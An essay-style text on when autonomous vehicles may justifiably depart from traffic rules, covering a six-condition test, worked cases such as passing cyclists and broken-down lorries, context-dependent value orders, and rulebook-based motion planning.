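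The legal defense of necessity is a useful model for a justified departure, but it was made for people who face an emergency and explain themselves afterwards. An engineer decides months in advance how thousands of cars will act, and cannot write a prosecutor's leniency into the software. A test for autonomous vehicles therefore has to examine the policy programmed into the cars as well as the individual act.

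### A reason that every vehicle could act on

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) offers a generalisation principle for judging whether an action is justified. It starts from the idea that a good reason does not depend on who has it. If I think certain reasons justify my action, I must accept that they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. I must then be able to believe rationally that my reasons would still hold if all those people acted on them.

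The main example is a thief who takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. His reasons depend on others not acting as he does, so the theft fails the test.

Kim and colleagues write the principle in modal logic, the logic of what is possible or necessary. An agent a has an action plan "if C, then A", where C stands for all the reasons and A for the action. The plan passes if

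◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

The part that begins with ∀x means that every agent x treats the reasons C as justifying A. The last two terms mean that the reasons still apply to a and that a acts on them. P means that all this is physically possible together, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it is. The plan has to list the most general reasons the agent regards as sufficient. The thief's plan, for instance, refers to any item in a shop, because his reasoning doesn't depend on the item being a watch.

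The principle suits software well, because an exception in a planner is already an if-then rule. Kim and colleagues treat the designer of the software as the agent. In one of their examples, an ambulance uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time.

An AV that enters a bus lane because the lane is empty fails in the same way, since the lane would be full if every car in the queue did it.

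However, the principle does not rule out every bad policy. Suppose an AV's policy is to cross a solid line whenever a cyclist is holding it up and the opposite lane is clear. If every car did this, cyclists would still hold up cars and the lane would still often be clear, so the policy passes. It would pass even if the crossings killed many people a year. Kim and colleagues claim only that the principle states a necessary condition, and they assess consequences with a separate principle of maximizing expected utility, the total benefit that the agent can rationally expect.

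### A test with six conditions

The guidelines, the necessity defence and the generalisation principle can each fill gaps in the others. The test below combines them, though none of them contains the whole test. An AV may plan to depart from a traffic rule only if all six conditions hold.

1. There is a weighty reason. The departure prevents an injury, lets an emergency service through or gets traffic past a complete blockage. Ordinary delay and discomfort do not count.
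2. No lawful alternative, such as braking, waiting or taking another route, would serve the purpose in time.
3. The departure adds no risk to vulnerable road users beyond a limit stated in advance.
4. It is the smallest departure that suffices, in distance, speed and duration.
5. The benefit reaches people other than the AV's occupants.
6. Every vehicle could act on the same reason without defeating it.

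The AV cannot make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. For example, a large benefit does not justify extra risk to a pedestrian. The limit on risk replaces the requirement that safety be "fully maintained". It protects vulnerable road users in particular, but the maximum acceptable risk still applies to everyone else, including oncoming drivers.

Including blockages makes the test more permissive than the European group's recommendation, which accepts only safety as a reason. The engineer who painted the line wanted to prevent dangerous overtaking, and presumably did not intend to close the road whenever something blocks one lane. A stationary queue also delays ambulances. Still, a legislator who disagreed could remove blockages from the list.

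The condition about occupants should not apply when an occupant's life is in danger, though the other five still should. If a passenger has a heart attack, for example, driving onto the pavement to get past a jam may benefit only that passenger. The Delft guideline excludes only the occupants' convenience. The German law of necessity expressly covers danger to the person who acts, and in *R v Willer* (1986) the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had driven on the pavement to escape a gang.

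Designers also have to put numbers on words such as "smallest". In a US experiment that the Scottish Law Commission describes, a person drove for just over an hour, trying to keep to the speed limit, while a computer recorded the car's speed. The researchers then asked 52 programmers to write code that counted the speeding violations. Some had to follow the letter of the law, some its intent, and others received further guidelines. Their programs found from 0 to 932 violations in the same data. An instruction such as "cross the line briefly" will leave more room for interpretation than "do not exceed the limit".

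### The cyclist and the broken-down lorry

The passenger's lateness fails the test because delay is not a weighty reason and the lost time matters mainly to the person in the car. The cyclist's unease and the frustration of the drivers in the queue do not change this. The AV also has lawful alternatives, since it can stay further back and pull over where there is room to let the queue pass.

This result could change if impatient drivers start overtaking both the AV and the cyclist and there is nowhere to pull over. The AV may then be able to prevent an injury by passing the cyclist while it has a clear view. The software would need evidence that this is happening. If designers had it treat every queue as about to become dangerous, the exception would cover almost every slow cyclist.

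A broken-down lorry blocking the lane is a much easier case. In Britain, the Highway Code allows drivers to cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so passing the lorry is not a departure. Where the law has no such exception, there is a strong reason to cross the lines, and everybody in the queue benefits. That reason would be just as strong if every car passed the lorry in turn. The AV should first check whether it can turn round and take another road, or whether police are already directing traffic.

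The remaining conditions determine how the AV should pass. Suppose the lorry is 16 metres long, the AV needs 10 metres at each end to pull out and back in, and it drives at 20 km/h. It then travels 36 metres in the opposite lane, which takes about 6.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 40 km/h covers 72 metres in that time, so the AV needs nearly 110 metres of clear road. It should also watch for people standing beside the lorry. If the lorry hides the road ahead, the AV may have to edge out to look, or wait for somebody to direct it.

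The AV may also mistake a traffic jam for a breakdown. A lorry waiting at a red light looks much like one that has broken down, and a car that pulls out to pass it may meet oncoming traffic at the junction. Designers could require flashing hazard lights, a minimum wait or confirmation from a remote operator before the AV passes. FiveAI, a British developer, proposed a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" that would include rules on when and how a vehicle may cross a centre line to get round an obstruction.

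### Mounting the pavement

The consultation covered three further cases. The Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles* (2019), reports that in the first case, 70 of 124 respondents would let an AV mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle.

An autonomous vehicle has a weighty reason to mount the kerb to let an ambulance through, and the benefit goes to somebody outside the car. If every vehicle in the queue did the same, the ambulance would get through sooner. But the vehicle should do so only if it cannot make room by moving forward or turning into a side road. The car industry's trade body expected mounting the kerb to become unnecessary once emergency vehicles can send radio warnings to the cars ahead.

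Pedestrians face most of the danger, and some of them cannot hear the siren or move away quickly. One respondent, the Confederation of Passenger Transport, suggested a maximum speed of about 5 km/h. The departure can pass the test if the AV keeps to that speed, can see that the stretch of pavement is empty, and mounts the kerb only as far as the ambulance needs. If anybody is standing there, the AV should wait for them to move.

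Swerving onto the pavement to avoid a child is harder to justify, even though the reason is stronger. The AV must brake first and may swerve only if braking is not enough, so it would reach the pavement at speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, warned that the sensors may not reach far enough, that people can step out of buildings and gardens, and that hitting the kerb can make the car hard to control. It expected swerving to be the best option extremely rarely in areas with a 30 mph limit. The test allows the swerve only if the car has good evidence that the pavement is empty.

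Mounting the pavement to let an oncoming car through a narrow street is not justified, because one of the cars can usually stop or reverse instead, and mounting the pavement only saves time.

### Exceeding the speed limit

British police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only for drivers who exceed the limit by at least 10 per cent plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Scottish Law Commission asked whether AVs should have the same tolerance and listed possible reasons: avoiding a collision, avoiding sharp braking at a lower limit, and maintaining traffic flow.

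The RAC, a motoring organization, asked 2,201 motorists about these reasons for speeding. Of those surveyed, 85 per cent supported speeding in the interests of safety, 75 per cent to avoid sharp braking and 68 per cent to help traffic flow. These figures show what drivers would accept, but the survey was not aimed at the pedestrians and cyclists whom a faster car might hit. A car at 35 mph has 36 per cent more kinetic energy than the same car at 30 mph.

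Avoiding sharp braking does not justify exceeding the speed limit, because the AV can slow down earlier. Keeping up with traffic is a stronger reason. Transport Canada told the consultation that differences in speed between vehicles can be a significant factor in collisions, and one of the Delft experts thought that matching realistic traffic speeds could be safer than holding strictly to the limit. But an AV can often reduce the danger lawfully by keeping to the slower lane and leaving room for others to pass. If it cannot, its designers would have to show that speeding prevents more injuries than it causes.

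In a collision example from the engineering firm Amey, an AV is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down vehicle ahead in its lane. It could speed up and pull in ahead of the lorry. In most such cases it could also brake and drop back behind the lorry, which is lawful and makes any crash less severe. Speeding up passes the test only when braking would not work, for example because a car is too close behind, and then only for a few seconds.

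Transport Systems Catapult expected any general tolerance to become the real limit "as manufacturers compete to make their products attractive". This motive fails the generalisation principle, because a manufacturer that lets its cars speed to arrive sooner than its rivals' cars gains an advantage only while the rivals keep to the limit.

### Edging through pedestrians

The last case is an AV that creeps towards people blocking its way, which might injure anyone who does not move. This may not break any specific rule if the AV has right of way, but it could break the general duty to drive with care and consideration. About 60 of the 125 respondents were strongly against it, and around 30 argued for it, mostly with restrictions.

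The main argument for departing from a rule comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. Himmelreich expected some pedestrians to exploit a car that always stops, which could keep it from getting anywhere. In one trial, people deliberately obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. Charles Fox, who studies interactions between AVs and pedestrians, concluded that an AV must pose a credible threat and have a small probability of carrying it out.

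Fox also acknowledged that the threat could be an unpleasant consequence other than a collision, and respondents suggested loud warnings and even spraying water. The AV could also choose a street with fewer people. These alternatives make it difficult to justify a threat of injury, especially since the purpose is usually only to avoid delay.

Creeping forward is different from accepting contact, a distinction Apollo Vehicle Safety drew in its response. A car that advances at walking pace or slower and always stops before it touches anyone may be acceptable in a busy shopping street. A car programmed to keep going despite a chance of contact fails the condition on risk to vulnerable users. People who don't move out of the way may be blind, deaf, or helping somebody lying in the road, and the software may not recognize this.

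A crowd that attacks the vehicle is different because the passenger may be in danger. That would be a strong reason to move, and the exception for an occupant's life could apply. But the vehicle still could not exceed the limit on risk, which also protects bystanders in the crowd. A designer who wanted the vehicle to force its way out would have to defend a higher limit for this situation and show that the software can tell an attack from a street party.

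### Tesla's rolling stops

Some departures involve no such dilemma. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its "Full Self-Driving" test software, a level 2 system, had a feature that let cars roll through stop signs at junctions where every approach has one. According to Tesla's recall report, a car could drive through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled the feature, the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, it had a good enough view, and none of the roads had a speed limit above 30 mph. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

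These restrictions resemble the limits a careful designer would put on a justified departure. Tesla reported no known crashes or injuries connected with the feature, so the recall does not show that rolling stops had hurt anyone. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature had no good reason to break the law. It saved the occupants a few seconds, and the car could easily have stopped fully. Many human drivers roll through junctions where the law requires a stop, but that would justify the feature only if Tesla showed that a car that stopped fully put somebody in danger.

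The generalisation principle would not have ruled out the feature that let cars roll through empty junctions. If every car did this, the junctions would still be empty and each car would still save a few seconds. The Delft guideline against departures for the occupants' convenience does rule it out, as long as a single car waiting behind does not count as the public.

### Will manufacturers write justifications that suit them?

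A critic could reply that manufacturers will always find a weighty reason to depart from a rule. They know more about their software than anyone else, and impatient customers pay them. Fox told the consultation about informal conversations with a carmaker whose brand is associated with assertiveness and masculinity. The company had shown some interest in programming its cars to behave toward other road users in a way that fits the brand.

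Under the test, the list of weighty reasons is short and excludes convenience, so a manufacturer cannot add "confident driving" to it. The reasons must also be general, so a company that wants its own cars to push into gaps has to accept the same behaviour from every rival's cars towards its own customers.

A manufacturer could still exaggerate a danger or underestimate a risk. Publication would help somewhat, and 71 of 115 respondents to the consultation wanted developers to publish their ethics policies, although there was some concern that these would turn into publicity. Richard Morris of Innovate UK, responding in a personal capacity, more usefully suggested documents detailed enough for an accident investigator to work out how the car should have behaved in a given crash. Before the cars go on sale, the manufacturer would have to write down the reason for a departure, the alternatives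 the software checks and the limit on risk. The car would then record the values it measured at each departure.

An investigator could compare a car's record with its documents and easily find a car that regularly crossed lines with 80 metres of clear road when its documents required 120. But the record cannot show whether 120 metres was the right figure. Somebody other than the manufacturer has to set or approve the limits, perhaps under an authorisation scheme like the one the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission later recommended.

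### Do small departures add up?

Even an honest manufacturer may overlook how a tiny risk adds up across a fleet. If each of the 54,000 recalled Teslas rolled through four stop signs a day, together they would make about 79 million rolling stops a year. If one in ten million led to a serious crash, the fleet would cause about eight such crashes a year.

The benefits also add up. If each rolling stop saved two seconds, the fleet would save about 44,000 hours, or five years, of people's time annually. A planner that summed harms and benefits might allow rolling stops if it gave crashes a low enough penalty. They would still fail the test, which excludes small time savings from the start, however many people share them.

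A limit on risk therefore has to cover the fleet's total as well as each manoeuvre. If a regulator allowed all rolling stops together to cause one extra serious crash a year, each stop could have at most a 1 in 79 million chance of causing one. No manufacturer could confirm a risk that small by road testing before release.

The short list of weighty reasons limits the total risk by keeping departures rare. If each car in a fleet of 100,000 AVs met one completely blocked lane a year, the fleet would make 100,000 such departures annually. Even if passing the obstacle carried a one-in-a-million risk of a serious crash, ten times the figure assumed for a rolling stop, the fleet could expect one serious crash in ten years. If the records contain repeated departures from the same rule at the same place, the road authority should probably change the rule or the road.

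## What context may change and what it may not

The test for departures is the same wherever an AV drives, but its result is not. Pulling out round a broken-down lorry can pass the test on a straight road and fail it just before a bend. Many people who want AVs to adapt to context have only this in mind, but the phrase can also mean something more ambitious. Context can change

- how a fixed principle applies, as when the same rule about stopping distance gives a lower speed beside a parked van than on an open road;
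- which rule is in force, as when a car crosses a border or enters a school zone;
- the ranking of values itself, as when punctuality comes before saving fuel on one trip and after it on another.

Designers need to separate how a car drives, which may change with context, from how much weight it gives to people's safety, which may not. A car can protect people by adjusting its speed to how far it can see, but it would endanger a cyclist if it gave their safety less weight because its passenger was running late.

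### Driving past a blocked view

The UK Highway Code tells drivers to go no faster than lets them stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Suppose an AV needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second it stops within

d = 0.5·v + v² / (2·6),

so with d metres of clear view it may drive at no more than

v = −3 + √(9 + 12·d).

A car that can see 12 metres ahead may drive at about 34 km/h, and one that can see 6 metres at about 22 km/h. If rain reduces braking deceleration to 4 m/s², the limit for 12 metres falls to 29 km/h. A human driver who can see 12 metres but takes 1.5 seconds to react should drive at 22 km/h even on a dry road. All these speeds follow from the principle that a vehicle should be able to stop within the distance its driver or sensors can see, so nobody has to decide again in each situation how much safety matters.

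The formula covers anything already standing in the road. But a pedestrian who steps out between two parked cars may appear only 3 metres ahead, and the formula allows 13 km/h for that distance. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Maurer, 2023) derives a speed limit that changes as the AV passes parked vehicles, and sets out what a designer has to assume about a person who may be hidden behind them.

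A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Let T be the time between the moment a pedestrian comes into view and the moment they reach the car's path. The car can either stop short of them or get its front past them in time, wherever they appear, as long as

v ≤ 2·6·(T − 0.5).

The table gives the highest speed for two pedestrians and for two gaps between the AV and the parked cars.

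| Gap to the parked cars | Adult walking at 1.5 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 22 km/h | No speed is low enough |
| 2.5 metres | 50 km/h | 14 km/h |

(Even at these speeds a pedestrian could still walk into the side of the car.)

A car designed to allow for a child running into the road could hardly use a narrow street with parked cars, but designing only for a walking adult would leave the child unprotected. Maurer stresses that such design decisions directly affect the risk AVs pose to pedestrians. Applying a fixed principle therefore still involves a moral choice, though a narrower one than ranking safety against time. That choice can reasonably vary with place and hour, since children are more likely to be outside a school at three in the afternoon than on an industrial estate at night.

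### Choosing a speed from a belief

*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a crosswalk with a blocked view. The researchers started from the values that drivers balance there, which are safety, legality and mobility. They used value sensitive design, a method for turning human values into engineering requirements over repeated rounds of design. Their software chooses the car's acceleration based on its current estimate of the probability that somebody is crossing. They ran it on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

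The mathematical model behind it is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the software acts step by step without knowing the full situation, keeps a probability for each possibility, and picks the action with the best expected result. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), a preprint on the same problem, describes one version. A simulated laser sensor divides the area up to 70 metres ahead into small tiles and marks each as free, occupied or hidden. The software uses the number of hidden tiles and any detection of a pedestrian to update the probability that somebody is on the crosswalk. It then sets the speed to between 0 and 100 percent of the desired speed, in steps of 10 percentage points.

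It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the path. It loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and 5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when it cannot see whether anyone is crossing. That limit is about 22 km/h, which is also the speed at which the car in the earlier example can stop within 6 metres.

Thornton compared this software with a simpler program that slows the car according to the number of hidden tiles. With a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, the simpler program slowed down, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The belief-based software cautiously slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck, because at that speed its steering planner planned too short a distance ahead to find a way round the parked vehicle. With the pedestrian in plain view, the belief-based software barely got round the vehicle before stopping at the crosswalk, while the simpler program managed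 this without trouble.

Part of the excess caution may come from the starting belief. The software initially assigns equal probability to every possibility, so it treats an occupied crosswalk as no less likely than an empty one, although few crosswalks are that busy. The solution method also assumes that the car will see everything at the next step, so it assigns no value to a manoeuvre that only improves the view. Thornton considers this acceptable because the available actions are not meant to gather information, but human drivers deal with blocked views largely by creeping forward to look.

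These were a few early simulations. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports a second round of design and tests of the resulting software on a closed road. The structure is useful for ethics because the penalties stay the same at every crosswalk, while the speed depends on what the car can see. If the car drives too cautiously or too aggressively, engineers can check whether the fault lies in the penalties, which express values, or in the beliefs, which are estimates of fact.

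### Local customs

An AV can usually tell from its position and a map which written rules apply, such as whether it may legally cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. Unwritten rules are harder to determine. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that a Dutch cyclist usually rides on unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, but that people in California could see the same behaviour as improper or even immoral. If "do not harm" were the only rule, the expert added, a Dutch cyclist would have to stop whenever a pedestrian might cross. The expert concluded that AVs should adjust how they yield to match what people in each place expect.

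Another expert was stricter, saying that an AV at a roundabout should obey the law even if local drivers behave unpredictably there. The AV should recognize unsafe habits so that it can get through, but not copy them.

An AV can follow both pieces of advice to some extent, because prediction and planning are separate stages of its software. Prediction should always reflect local custom. In a town where drivers often fail to give way at roundabouts, the AV should expect them to pull out and leave room for it. Planning should reflect custom only where the custom is harmless. Who goes first where a road narrows is largely a matter of convention, like driving on the left, and any convention works if everybody follows the same one. An AV that ignores the local convention confuses people and makes nobody safer. A local habit of speeding past a school doesn't help drivers coordinate, so the AV has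 no reason to copy it.

The Dutch yielding habit is an intermediate case. It works for cyclists partly because a bicycle is light, narrow and easy to steer round somebody, and a 1,500 kg car has none of these advantages. Visitors and small children may not know the custom. The AV could respect it by not stopping for every pedestrian standing back from the kerb, as long as it drives slowly enough to stop if one of them steps out. Custom would then affect when the car starts to slow down, but would not change the limit on risk.

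Each of these views rests on a single expert's remarks, and neither shows how pedestrians in Delft or Los Angeles respond to a driverless car. Designers would have to observe this in each city, and again as people get used to AVs.

### Does the ranking of values ever need to change?

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a post by five researchers, gives what seems to be a clear example of context changing priorities. Arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but less on a leisure trip.

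But the ranking of the values need not have changed. A ten-minute delay could lose the passenger a contract on the way to the meeting, but only make them miss the start of the picnic. A planner that measured lateness by its consequences and fuel by the litre would drive faster to the meeting than to the picnic, using the same weights for both. Similarly, when a passenger has a heart attack, a life is at stake, so breaking a traffic rule to arrive sooner does not mean that punctuality now outranks the rule.

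With enough conditions, anyone can describe a change in how a car ranks its priorities as one fixed principle. That description is useful only if designers can write the conditions down beforehand and the car can detect them. A car cannot measure how much being late will matter to somebody, but a workable substitute is to let the passenger select "in a hurry" and to rank punctuality higher when they do.

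People are also entitled to choose some rankings. A passenger may prefer a smooth ride to a fast one today and the reverse tomorrow, since both interests are the passenger's own. One country may accept slower traffic than its neighbour to reduce injuries. Neither case shows that the car should work out a new ranking for itself, or that a passenger may give less weight to a cyclist's safety. Changing a ranking with context is therefore sometimes convenient and sometimes legitimate, but it never seems necessary to protect people outside the car.

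This holds even for the Delft experts who cited safety for opposite manoeuvres. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a single reason can support opposite behaviours, but everyone who mentioned safety counted a lower risk in a manoeuvre's favour. Better measurements of the risks could therefore settle much of the disagreement without anyone changing their values.

Measurements would not settle every disagreement, because Suryana and colleagues found that the experts' values differed too.

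The study's recommendations are also in tension. Its first guideline is that AVs should always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users first. Elsewhere, Suryana and colleagues report that experts rank reasons fluidly, which they see as a difficulty for fixed hierarchies, and they recommend that developers let the car prioritize reasons according to real-time conditions. One expert illustrates the problem, since they describe this person as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle but also list them among those who thought the AV should overtake across the double yellow line.

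The two recommendations are compatible if the fixed part of the ranking is short. The cyclist's protection could stay at the top everywhere, while the order of comfort, efficiency, emissions and courtesy varied below it. This is close to the study's summary, in which secondary values count only if safety is not compromised. If "real-time conditions" could also move the cyclist down the list, the first recommendation would have no effect.

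### Particularists and their opponents

Philosophers have long disputed whether morality can be written down as principles. Jonathan Dancy, who defends particularism, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a consideration can favour an action in one situation and count for nothing, or against it, in another. A passenger's enjoyment is normally a reason to take the coast road. But if the passenger enjoys frightening cyclists, that enjoyment is no reason to pass them closely, and arguably makes doing so worse. On this view, a good driver sees what matters in each case rather than applying a set of principles.

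Defenders of general principles can reply that a principle may contain its own conditions, such as "enjoyment counts unless it comes from somebody else's fear". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued along these lines that reasons can vary with context even if morality is fully principled. Dancy answers that nothing guarantees the list of conditions will be complete.

Courtesy is a better example for Dancy than safety, because reducing risk always counted in favor of an action in the Delft interviews. Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is kind on a street with one lane in each direction. If a second lane runs in the same direction and a driver there cannot see the pedestrian, stopping may lead the pedestrian into the path of that driver's car. A defender of principles will say that courtesy has value only when it helps the other person. That may be true, but an engineer who had programmed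 a car to stop for waiting pedestrians would have learned about that condition from an accident.

Defenders of principles have the stronger case where AVs are concerned, whatever is true of morality in general. Regulators cannot approve a car whose only specification is good judgement, because they would have nothing to test it against. People would also need grounds for trusting example-trained software in situations that its examples did not include, even though such software may look like a particularist driver because nobody wrote its principles down. Dancy's warning that no list of conditions is ever complete remains useful in a smaller way, because if he is right, the car needs instructions for situations its list does not cover.

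### Stating the value order in advance

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues propose such instructions in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (EUMAS 2025). Their value-aligned operational design domain lists the usual roads, weather and other driving conditions, but also specifies which goals the AV may trade against each other under those conditions, any ranking among those goals, and when someone else must decide.

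The table shows their motorway example.

| Part of the domain | Content |
|---|---|
| Goals the AV may trade off | Lower emissions, shorter travel time and smooth traffic flow, with no order among them |
| Condition for entering | The AV does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Conditions for staying | The AV is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is heading for the agreed destination |
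| Condition for asking the driver | The AV is 85 per cent confident that the trip will take over 20 per cent longer, which is the limit the driver has set |
| Condition for handing over control | The AV is 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds |

The gap between 60 and 30 seconds presumably stops the AV from switching in and out of the domain near an exit. An AV that leaves one domain may also enter another with a different value order, so a trip becomes a series of domains.

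AIhub describes some priority orders as fixed, such as safety over comfort, and others as open. This division fits the short fixed ranking that makes sense of the Delft guidelines. It also sets in advance who may change what, since the driver in the example can adjust the tolerance for delay but nothing that affects other people's safety.

In the cyclist scenario, a 20 per cent tolerance on a 20-minute trip allows a 4-minute delay, which the AV reaches after 8 minutes behind the bicycle. It would then ask the passenger what to do, or ask sooner if it could predict the delay. The domain could let the passenger choose another route or accept being late, but not waive a rule that protects somebody else.

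The proposal also depends on the car detecting conflicts between values. In another example from Rakow and colleagues, a prototype passes cyclists closely because it has a goal of saving time and cannot detect their discomfort. It therefore never requests human input. Designers could give it sensors and software that recognize signs of discomfort, forbid close passes altogether, or relax the goal of saving time. Forbidding close passes looks the most reliable because it works even when the car fails to detect a cyclist's discomfort. If cyclists still complain, developers can start recording conditions such as lighting or splashing water until they find the cause.

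A car also needs accurate facts to apply a value order correctly. The AIhub post opens with a dog running into the road and states that swerving towards an oncoming car or a roadside barrier would risk only material damage. That may be true at walking pace, but at 50 km/h either could injure people, and a car that ranked animals above property would swerve for the dog on a false assumption.

Rakow and colleagues admit that it is unclear how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest patterns such as putting environmental concerns before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. Such a quota is reasonable for emissions, where only the total matters, but not for safety, because driving carefully for half a trip does not make up for injuring a cyclist in the other half. They offer a design and a list of open problems, including how to hand over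 control in time, but nobody has yet shown that a network of such domains works on the road.

### Language models as readers of context

An AV needs a way to check every condition in such a domain. It can use maps and ordinary sensors to establish that it is on a motorway, but these are less help with a handwritten diversion sign or a police officer pointing to the wrong side of the road. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, could describe such a scene and retrieve the local rule that applies.

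Rare exceptions are dangerous because even an accurate model can be wrong most of the times it reports one. Suppose that there is a real reason to cross, such as an officer's signal, at 1 in every 1,000 solid lines an AV meets. Suppose also that the model detects 99 per cent of these exceptions and wrongly reports one at 1 per cent of the other lines. In 1,000 encounters it will report about 11 exceptions, and about 10 of them will be false. If the car crossed each time the model reported an exception, it would be wrong to do so about nine times in ten.

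Designers should look at the error rate for each kind of report, because a single average hides the differences. They can also limit how the car responds to each kind. If the model reports a school, a flood or a crowd, the car can slow down at once, because a false alarm causes only a short delay. If it reports that a rule no longer applies, the car should keep following the rule until a second source, such as a map update or a remote operator, confirms the change. The model can also retrieve the wrong state's law and explain it fluently, so a map that engineers have checked is the better source for fixed rules.

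### How much flexibility other people can live with

Brad Hooker, a philosopher who defends moral rules (not the Hooker behind the generalization principle), objects to particularism because people could not rely on someone who decides every case afresh. The objection is more serious for a car, because a pedestrian has a second or two to guess what the car will do and usually cannot ask.

Flexibility also makes testing harder. If an AV's value order depends on 10 yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, and a tester who checks each condition separately will miss any fault that appears only when two occur together. This is a practical reason to keep the number of value orders small, even if a larger number would suit more situations.

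A car that adapts to visible conditions can be easier to predict than one that always does the same thing. Drivers and pedestrians expect a car to slow down in fog or beside a parked van, and one that held a constant speed would surprise them. They can follow a change in behaviour if they can see what caused it, but they cannot see that the passenger has a meeting or that somebody has set the tolerance for delay to 20 per cent.

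Designers could therefore let the AV's behaviour towards other people depend mainly on facts those people can observe. The passenger's private preferences would still affect the route, the cabin temperature and how gently the car pulls away on an empty road, but not how much room it gives a cyclist. A medical emergency on board is an exception, which the car can signal to others by switching on its hazard lights.

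## Ordering the rules in a planner

A planner compares many candidate paths several times a second, so engineers have to turn defaults, risk limits and rankings of values into something software can compute. One way is to rank the rules by importance and measure how much each path violates each rule. The AV then looks for the path that keeps the important rules and breaks the less important ones as little as possible.

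### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a design, which they call a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the parts supplier Aptiv.

Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) of at least 0. The outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. A score of 0 means the outcome complies, and a higher score means a worse violation. The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed limit scores 1 for any speeding at all, a car that must exceed it briefly cannot lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess speed.

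A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Mathematicians call this kind of order a preorder. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule x breaks more than y does, x breaks some more important rule less. If x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, x is better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank them.

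When the rules form a single list, each rule has lexical priority over the ones below it. The planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves down to the next rule only if they tie. At the other extreme, designers can give all rules equal rank and merge them into one weighted sum, which is the ordinary cost function.

Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that does best in such a comparison. Some path always breaks the rules least, so the planner never has to treat a situation as having no permitted path. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, illustrate this method with a broken-down vehicle that an AV cannot pass without leaving its lane. The best path in their example passes the vehicle without a collision and then returns to the lane, while a path that passes but stays in the other lane ranks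 lower.

### Four rules behind a cyclist

A small rulebook for the cyclist scenario could contain four rules, with the most important at the top.

1. Do not collide with anybody.
2. Leave at least 1.5 metres when passing the cyclist.
3. Do not cross the line.
4. Make progress.

As before, the lane is 3 metres wide, the AV is 2 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up half a metre at the edge of the lane. The opposite lane is empty, and no path leads to a collision. The table lists each path's violations.

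| Path | Collision | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1 metre | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow overtake | 0 | 0.5 metres | 0.5 metres | 0 |
| Wide overtake | 0 | 0 | 1 metre | 0 |

All four paths tie on collisions. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past and the narrow overtake, and the line rule eliminates the wide overtake. This leaves only following, so the planner selects it without comparing delays.

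A designer who finds 20 minutes too long might rank progress above the rule against crossing the line. The AV would then overtake, but it would also cross the line to overtake on any other road, even to save one second, if it could leave 1.5 metres and avoid a collision.

The designer could also rank the line and progress below clearance but not against each other. Following and the wide overtake then both beat the two closer passes, because they do better on clearance. Neither beats the other, since following is better on the line and the wide overtake is better on progress. This leaves two undominated paths, and the ordering doesn't determine which one the planner should choose.

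| How the line and progress rank | Following costs 20 minutes | Following costs 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Line above progress | Follow | Follow |
| Progress above the line | Wide overtake | Wide overtake |
| Unranked | Either | Either |

Giving the two rules equal rank and adding up their weighted violations would make the length of the delay count, but it would also turn the line back into a penalty that a long enough delay could outweigh.

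None of these orders can express the policy of keeping to the line unless there is a good reason to cross. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the lane and a recovery truck will arrive in 20 minutes. Waiting behind the lorry scores 0, 0, 0 and 20 minutes, the same as following the cyclist, and passing it 1 metre over the line scores the same as the wide overtake. Every ordering of these four rules therefore gives the same decision in both cases, whereas the test for justified departures lets the AV pass the lorry but not the cyclist.

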